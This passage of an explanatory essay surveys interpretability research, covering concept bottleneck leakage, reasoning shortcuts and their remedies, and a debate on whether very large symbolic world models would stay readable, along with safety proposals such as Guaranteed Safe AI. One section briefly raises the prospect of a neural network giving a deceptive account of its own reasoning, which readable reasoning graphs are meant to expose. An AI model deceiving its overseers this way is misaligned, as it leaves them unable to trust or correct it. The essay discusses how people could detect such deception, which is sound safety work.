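| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Each design was run only once, so small differences mean little. ECBM's near-zero score in the last row is not a success, because the model gets it by predicting the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, even though those concepts are clean.

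Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for extra information. The simplest way to counter leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad hoc way to create the bottleneck that the standard design lacks. Rounding would stop the leak in the bird example, but it would also remove all the accuracy that came from the leak.

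That cost is why some researchers defend leakage. Designers rarely think of every concept that matters, and some models deliberately include a side channel from the input to the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that such models can become much less accurate if they have to rely on the concepts alone. Barbiero and colleagues accept task leakage if designers control it well, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable. An open side channel is better for readers than a hidden one, because someone who knows that part of the answer bypasses the concepts will not mistake them for the whole explanation.

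The final layer can go wrong as well, because a concept bottleneck model learns it from data. Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. The model might represent odd digits by 1 and even digits by 0, and subtract the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the right answer on all the training data, but gives −1 instead of 1 in the missing case. Marconato and colleagues call such failures *joint reasoning shortcuts*, since the concepts, the rules or both may be wrong. Joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels help less against them, because a model can learn every concept correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

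### Checking a name against examples

The direct way to check the grounding of the concept "pedestrian" is to collect images that people have labeled as showing pedestrians and measure how often the concept is active on them. This weakens the last step of Wentworth's argument. A neuron and a named concept both need such a test, but the tester can use the concept's name to choose the images. For an unnamed neuron, someone first has to guess what it might stand for.

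Without marked images, researchers can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If two networks predict the labels equally well but disagree about where the pedestrians are, at least one has taken a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks may all have taken the same shortcut.

Renaming the concepts after training sometimes works. If a network always outputs 8 for a 4 and 4 for an 8, swapping the two labels fixes the error. But if it outputs 6 for two different digits, renaming can't separate them.

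### The cost of better grounding

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the mappings the network can learn. Each remedy changes at least one of these.

*Concept labels* change the objective. In published results summarised by Marconato and colleagues, these labels removed all shortcuts from benchmarks with digits, geometric patterns and simple rendered objects, but not from BDD-OIA. Labelling is expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts. A large pretrained model could do it instead, but such models still get some basic visual concepts wrong.

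*Training on several tasks at once* tightens the rules. In the toy case with two training examples, each extra task rules out some of the 60 mappings:

| What the network has to get right | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| the sum | 60 |
| the sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| the sum and the product | 4 |
| all three | 1 |

Even with both the sum and the product, the network could still swap the digits within either pair, because 5 + 4 and 5 × 4 give the same results as 4 + 5 and 4 × 5. The comparison determines the order. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum and the product alone leave only the correct mapping, which suggests that it is hard to tell by eye whether a set of tasks is sufficient, and that a solver should check. The extra tasks also need their own labels.

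Some remedies need no new labels. A designer can require the network's concepts to contain enough information to redraw the image. This stops the network from using one symbol for two different digits, but 36 of the 60 mappings keep all four digits distinct and would still be possible. Redrawing a street scene is also far harder than redrawing a digit. The method in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each output of the network to exactly one logical statement. In experiments on variants of the digit task, this significantly reduced shortcuts compared with methods that pass on soft probabilities.

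*Prototypes* make good use of a few labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) trains a network to place each image at a point in an abstract space. The labelled examples of a concept define its centre, and a new image probably shows the concept whose centre is nearest. If the squared distance from the image to the centre is 1 for "red light" and 4 for "pedestrian", and these are the only possible concepts, the probability of a red light is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

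In an ordinary network, a few labelled images have little influence on how the rest of the training data shape the concepts. With prototypes, every unlabelled image moves in a way that depends on both the rules and its distance from the labelled examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report the effect of a single labelled example per concept on DeepProbLog, measured by the average F1 score of its concepts:

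| Task | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Digit addition with a restricted set of digit pairs | 4% | 96% |
| Patterns of geometric shapes | 25% | 94% |

The 4% means that a standard predictor had learned almost none of the concepts it was supposed to reason with. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) likewise uses one labelled example per concept to resolve the ambiguity that the task labels leave.

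The theory behind prototypes assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same centre. This is plausible for digits but less so for pedestrians, who can be near, far, sitting or half hidden behind a van. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, but according to Marconato and colleagues' summary, prototypes do not remove all of its shortcuts.

When removing the remaining shortcuts is impractical, a model's confidence scores can at least show which of its concepts are ambiguous. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks that fit the labels but differ in their concepts as much as possible. For example, one network might swap pedestrians and red lights while another does not. Their averaged predictions have low confidence for those two concepts and high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree, so users know which parts of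 an explanation to distrust. The method doesn't remove the shortcuts, and it requires training five to ten networks instead of one.

Such a model must be able to represent links between concepts. Suppose one switch on the staircase is up and the other is down, but the model cannot determine which is which. It should give each of the two possibilities a probability of 0.5, and the light is certain to be on in both. A model that treats the switches as independent can only give each one a probability of 0.5 of being up. It then gives a probability of 0.25 to both being up and 0.25 to both being down, so the probability that the light is on falls to 0.5. Many predictors assume independence because it makes inference faster, so they cannot represent this kind of uncertainty without getting labels wrong. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids the assumption by filling in the concepts step by step with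 a single network, and it matches or outperforms bears at estimating its own uncertainty.

These estimates also reduce the amount of labelling needed. If the networks in an ensemble differ only on pedestrians and red lights, people can label those two concepts and skip green lights. In tests of bears, choosing labels this way improved the concepts with fewer annotations than using an ordinary predictor's uncertainty, because such a predictor tends to be confident even about concepts it has swapped.

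## Whether very large symbolic models would stay readable

The rule for the ambulance fits in one sentence, and someone with enough labelled photographs could check its two concepts. An AI system with a well-read adult's knowledge would need far more symbols and rules. Some researchers hope that a symbolic, probabilistic model of that size would still be readable, while others expect it to be nearly as opaque as a neural network. Nobody has built such a model, so both sides argue from much smaller systems and from experience with ordinary software.

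### Billions of nodes without names

In comments on Wentworth's essay about labels, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes says he expects people to be unable to read a probabilistic model built for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work, unless interpretability research advances dramatically. He accepts that such a model may need fewer parts than a neural network for the same task. But he thinks it would still have millions, billions or trillions of unnamed nodes, which an algorithm would infer from data.

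Byrnes argues that a symbolic model with 5 parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network with 5,000. If the two models need a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the symbolic one is still much smaller, but neither is readable. At one second per parameter, reading the smaller one would take about 32,000 years.

Another commenter doubted that the symbolic model would be much smaller. He argued that a flexible probabilistic program generally needs about as many parameters as a network, and needs far fewer only when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model. Neither he nor Byrnes offered measurements.

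People could avoid nameless nodes by writing all the knowledge themselves, but that seems hopeless for a model of the whole world. Byrnes gives the example that tyres are usually black. Even this fact needs a long list of exceptions, because some tyres are other colours and black ones do not look black when they are muddy. Cyc, a project that tried to write down common sense by hand, ran into this problem for decades. If people do not write the facts, a learning algorithm has to find them. That algorithm may be short and readable, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and reading it reveals very little about what GPT-3 learned.

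A researcher in program synthesis objected that readable alternatives to neural networks already exist, such as decision trees that imitate a trained network. Someone replied that a reader could trace any single output of a tree imitating GPT-3 but could not predict what the tree would do in a new situation. Prediction would be especially hard if the tree worked through a problem step by step, using each output as its next input. The first researcher thought that being able to trace a decision was already an improvement on neural networks, and that the same complaint applied to any large program. He did not know whether such trees could match the best models of the time.

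### Game engines, renderers and epidemic simulators

The writer Gwern proposed a general law in the same discussion: any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Xuan, in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, gave three counterexamples. Unity is a game engine, which models how objects move and collide. Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image. GLEAMviz simulates the worldwide spread of a disease. No single person may understand all of any of these systems, but Xuan considers them far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models. (Xuan works on probabilistic programming and publishes as Tan Zhi-Xuan.)

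Byrnes agreed that Gwern's law was an exaggeration, since even the model that learned to draw handwritten characters is useful. He preferred the weaker claim that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be *sufficient for AGI*. The three simulators are not counterexamples to that claim.

These systems also differ from a learned model because people wrote and named their parts. A developer who wants to change how a ball rolls can search for "friction", read the documentation and, if necessary, ask a colleague. Programmers divided these systems into modules so that nobody would have to know them all. Xuan acknowledges this difference and says the hard part is getting machines to do what human designers do, which program synthesis is only beginning to manage.

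Writing a model in a probabilistic language does not automatically give it this structure. In *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of the statistical language Stan, one contributor says that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" unless their authors write them to be understood. He adds that authors at least have that option and usually take it.

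The simulators also leave out most of what a general world model would have to contain. A game engine can calculate how a tyre bounces, but the developer has to specify that it is black. Repetition can also account for much of a simulator's size. Suppose an epidemic model covers 3,000 cities and uses the same three equations for each, one for people who can catch the disease, one for people who have it and one for people who have recovered. The model has 9,000 equations, but a reader has to learn only three, along with a table of populations and travel. Common-sense knowledge has much less repetition of this kind. Even a reader who knows the three equations has to run the simulation to find out which city the epidemic reaches first.

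Wentworth argued that large programs written by people are also uninterpretable. Their variables stop matching their names, and he thinks many ordinary bugs are of this kind. For example, an airline's variable "passengers" might count tickets, which is correct until the airline lets babies fly without one. He considers the problem much more severe when an algorithm generates the program. XCON supports his claim about programs written by people, since people wrote and named all its rules and its maintainers still struggled to predict the effects of a change.

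The analogy shows that teams can work with symbolic systems too large for any one person to understand. It is weak evidence that a learned model of similar size would be equally usable, because nobody would have designed its modules for human readers.

### Names for learned parts

Xuan says a model has *structural interpretability* if its parts and the connections between them are of a kind that people can reason about, and *naming interpretability* if the parts also have informative names. She agrees that many methods for learning programs or Bayesian networks produce uninformative names, but most of the learned programs she knows of have a readable structure because they are written in languages that people designed.

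Byrnes accepts this for the handwriting model, where every program consists of strokes and relations. He doubts it would hold for a model perhaps a billion times more complicated, which would have to cover tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and when to try a particular inequality in a maths problem. He also asks how anyone could automatically find English names for the intuitions that physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics or that Martin Luther King used when writing a speech.

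Naming a billion nodes by hand, at one minute each, would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Language models could do it faster, and systems such as LILO already document small libraries of learned functions automatically. But even if 99% of the names were right, ten million would be wrong. An explanation that mentioned 50 nodes would have only about a 60% chance of naming them all correctly, if the errors were independent.

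A more basic obstacle is that a learned part may not match any idea that people have a word for. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, sufficiently advanced agents tend to form similar concepts of the world. If so, many learned parts would correspond to familiar ideas, and automatic naming would be much easier. The hypothesis still needs experimental support.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. People add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Roughly, it treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. People could name and explain the network's parts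 only after researchers had worked this out, and a labelling program that knew only the usual method could easily have missed it.

### A difference of degree

Several people in the discussion took a position between Byrnes and Xuan. One argued that it matters how much designers build each part for a job they understand and work out how the parts fit together, instead of letting an algorithm optimise the whole system at once. He thought separate parts would let people scale a system further before it became dangerously misaligned, though it might perform considerably worse. Developers could recover some of the lost speed by training a fast neural network to imitate the slow symbolic reasoning, but this would bring back some of the original problem.

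Wentworth agreed that this makes probabilistic models more interpretable as a matter of degree, but he thought the central task, finding out what the internal parts correspond to in the world, is basically the same for both kinds of model. The other commenter accepted that the difference is mostly one of degree for *learned* probabilistic models, and was not sure it is large.

Another commenter guessed how much it would help to turn a very large neural network into a somewhat smaller Bayesian network with a correct name for every node. If people needed to close 1,000 units of an "interpretability gap" before they could safely trust the model with critical decisions, he thought this conversion would close between 1 and 5. Even with a paragraph of accurate description for each node, the number of nodes would overwhelm readers. He added that the conversion might be worth more in combination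 with other methods.

A stronger argument for explicit models is that we know what computation they perform. Wentworth says it would be huge progress to discover that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on some enormous network of variables, even if nobody could yet read the variables. If we build a system that runs an inference algorithm on an explicit Bayesian network, we know this from the start. We would know that any change in the probability of rain came from the evidence and the tables, and that the system was not also doing some other kind of work, such as planning.

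Wentworth partly accepted this argument. He pointed out that the advantage comes from the inference algorithm, because a Bayesian network and a neural network are otherwise both circuits in which each node depends on a few others. The advantage would shrink if exact inference took too long. A designer might then train a neural network to approximate the inference, as A-NeSI does, and the reader would no longer know exactly which computation produced an answer.

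### Opacity from the domain

The most direct attack on the search for readable alternatives is *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. A neural network consists of large blocks of numbers, and people often blame those blocks for its opacity. 1a3orn thinks the blame belongs to the subject matter. The argument has three steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires a very large number of simple, connected units. Intelligent animals have them, and decades of work on other designs lost to neural networks within a few years.
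2. Among the designs of this kind that we know to be possible, synchronous matrix operations are the easiest to read. In a brain, cells fire at different times, and merely measuring the strength of one connection can be a massive undertaking.
3. Even if the first two steps are wrong, any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent most of what people write about, and representations of the whole world are hard to understand in any format.

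The third step matters most here because it also applies to symbolic models. From it, 1a3orn predicts that any model which reaches the *perplexity* of today's networks will be very hard to interpret at first. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A single readable model with the same perplexity as today's networks would refute the prediction.

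Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved a limit on how small a general predictor can be. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex too. This rules out a short, universal predictor that needs no further knowledge. However, the theorem concerns *every* sequence up to that complexity, and the real world might be more regular. The theorem also constrains readability much less than size, because it doesn't rule out a long predictor made of readable sections.

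*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* also drew objections. One was that a system that keeps its world model separate from its *value function* (an estimate of how good a situation is) is easier to interpret than one that mixes them, even if nobody can read either part. Another was that evolution never selected brains for readability, so brains tell us little about how readable an intelligent system could be. The same critic doubted the second step because nobody has tried to interpret a brain-like asynchronous network, since nobody can yet program one that works. He would have said only that matrices *might* be the least bad option.

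Designers can also push a neural network towards a more readable form. Training might penalise every connection so that only a few remain, or search for symbolic programs that may contain small neural networks. *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* argues that a weak push leaves the system about as messy as before, while a strong one makes it much less capable. Useful levels of sparsity are said to make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, so a training run that normally costs $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. The essay leaves open that someone may find a setting that helps without losing too much capability. Its figure is for sparse neural networks and does not show what symbolic models would cost.

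Xuan expects readable programs to lose more performance on some tasks than on others. They may do worse at low-level vision, where the useful patterns have no names, but she sees less reason for a loss in areas such as furniture, where a few kinds of parts combine in many ways. Results from neural probabilistic circuits roughly fit this, since the version built from written rules lost accuracy on animals but not on traffic signs.

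### Neural interpretability in 2025

Researchers can now read some of what is inside neural networks, so a comparison with symbolic models has to take those findings into account. 1a3orn cites a neuron that responds to Pokémon, another that responds to Catholicism, and an edit that made a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. These experimental results concern single parts, and 1a3orn concedes that nobody has explained the vast majority of the weights in larger models.

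Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network. People should be able to use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. They describe three steps, in which researchers divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses.

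The first step is already difficult, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and so do larger units called attention heads. Researchers therefore look for more meaningful units with methods such as *sparse dictionary learning*, which describes the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few learned features. Sharkey and colleagues write that current methods for dividing networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations, and that the field is still far from most of its goals.

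A symbolic model would be much easier to split into parts, since its rules and tables are already separate. People would still have to understand how the parts work together, and the interactions between a billion rules could be as hard to follow as those between a billion neural features. People might also have no concepts for what a good model learns. Sharkey and colleagues mention a neural network only 1% the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next piece of a text better than people do. A symbolic model with the same accuracy would have to use regularities that people do not normally use, even if its parts had familiar names.

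### Growing a small system step by step

Supporters of another proposal, *inherently interpretable architectures*, want to start with a small system that they definitely understand and enlarge it slightly at each stage. Before each enlargement, they would predict what the new system will learn and how quickly, given its design, objective and training data. They would then train it and compare the results with the prediction. If the prediction failed, they would return to the theory before adding anything else. They would take smaller steps as the system approached human abilities.

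The design would assign each function to a particular module and store the system's reasoning in a form that people can read, such as a graph. A plan to deceive would appear in the graph, whereas a neural network's own account of its reasoning could be deceptive. Supporters regard neurosymbolic systems as the best starting point, though not a requirement, because a change to one module is easier to track than a change spread over a whole network. They also want a high standard of understanding, in which a person can see how a system's parts produce the result. By that standard, a boy who has only heard that faulty wiring burned down his house understands the fire less well than his father, who knows how bad wiring can start one.

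Unlike a list of readable components, this method tests the whole system at every stage. It also gives researchers an early sign that they are losing their understanding of it. If staff at Digital had regularly predicted the effects of new rules, they might have found XCON's problems sooner.

The method could still stop far short of general intelligence. If predictions begin to fail at ten thousand components, researchers learn where their understanding ends but not necessarily how to extend it. Supporters admit that practical obstacles may prevent anyone from building the features they want, and that fully readable reasoning may not be flexible or precise enough for high performance. Readers can also detect a deceptive plan in a graph only if they can recognise it among millions of other nodes. So far, the method is a research plan, without results at a scale that would settle the dispute.

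### Safety proofs and explicit world models

Some proposals for safe AI depend on an explicit model of the world. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a family of designs that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves, relative to the world model, that the AI meets the specification or that the probability of harm is below some bound.

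A computer can check such a proof, so people do not have to follow every line. But the proof relies on the model, so somebody still has to judge whether the model is accurate and whether the symbols in the specification refer to the right things. The proposal allows the model to be more or less readable. In a weak version, the world model is a black-box simulator learned from data. In a much stronger one, human experts have audited the entire model, which they can do only if they can divide it into parts and check the connections between them as well as the parts themselves.

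Bengio's *Scientist AI* (2025) is a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another answers questions with probabilities that take the competing theories into account. A person might be able to read each theory, but the answer would depend on all of them together, as in the average of many rule lists that Letham and colleagues no longer considered interpretable. The design also relies on neural networks to approximate the calculation, so readable theories would not by themselves make the answer readable.

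A common argument for building from explicit parts comes from computer security. People rarely get a secure program by taking an arbitrary one and trying to prove it safe afterwards. They do better if they restrict how they write it, for example by using a formal language that makes proofs easy. Symbolic form alone is not enough of a restriction, as the Collatz problem shows. Start with any positive whole number and repeat two rules:

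- If the number is even, halve it.
- If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1.

Starting from 26, this reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A child can apply both rules, but nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A learned program with millions of rules could contain many problems like this one, unless its designers chose a language that excludes them.

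Making only an AI's values readable would greatly reduce the amount of reading, but a reader would still have to check parts of its world model. Some people think the rest could stay opaque, because the AI's goals might be fairly short, while nobody could expect to read everything a superhuman AI knows, including many things that people do not understand. But a goal such as "do not harm people" uses the world model's symbols for "harm" and "people", and a reader would have to check what those symbols respond to, including in situations that nobody has yet seen.
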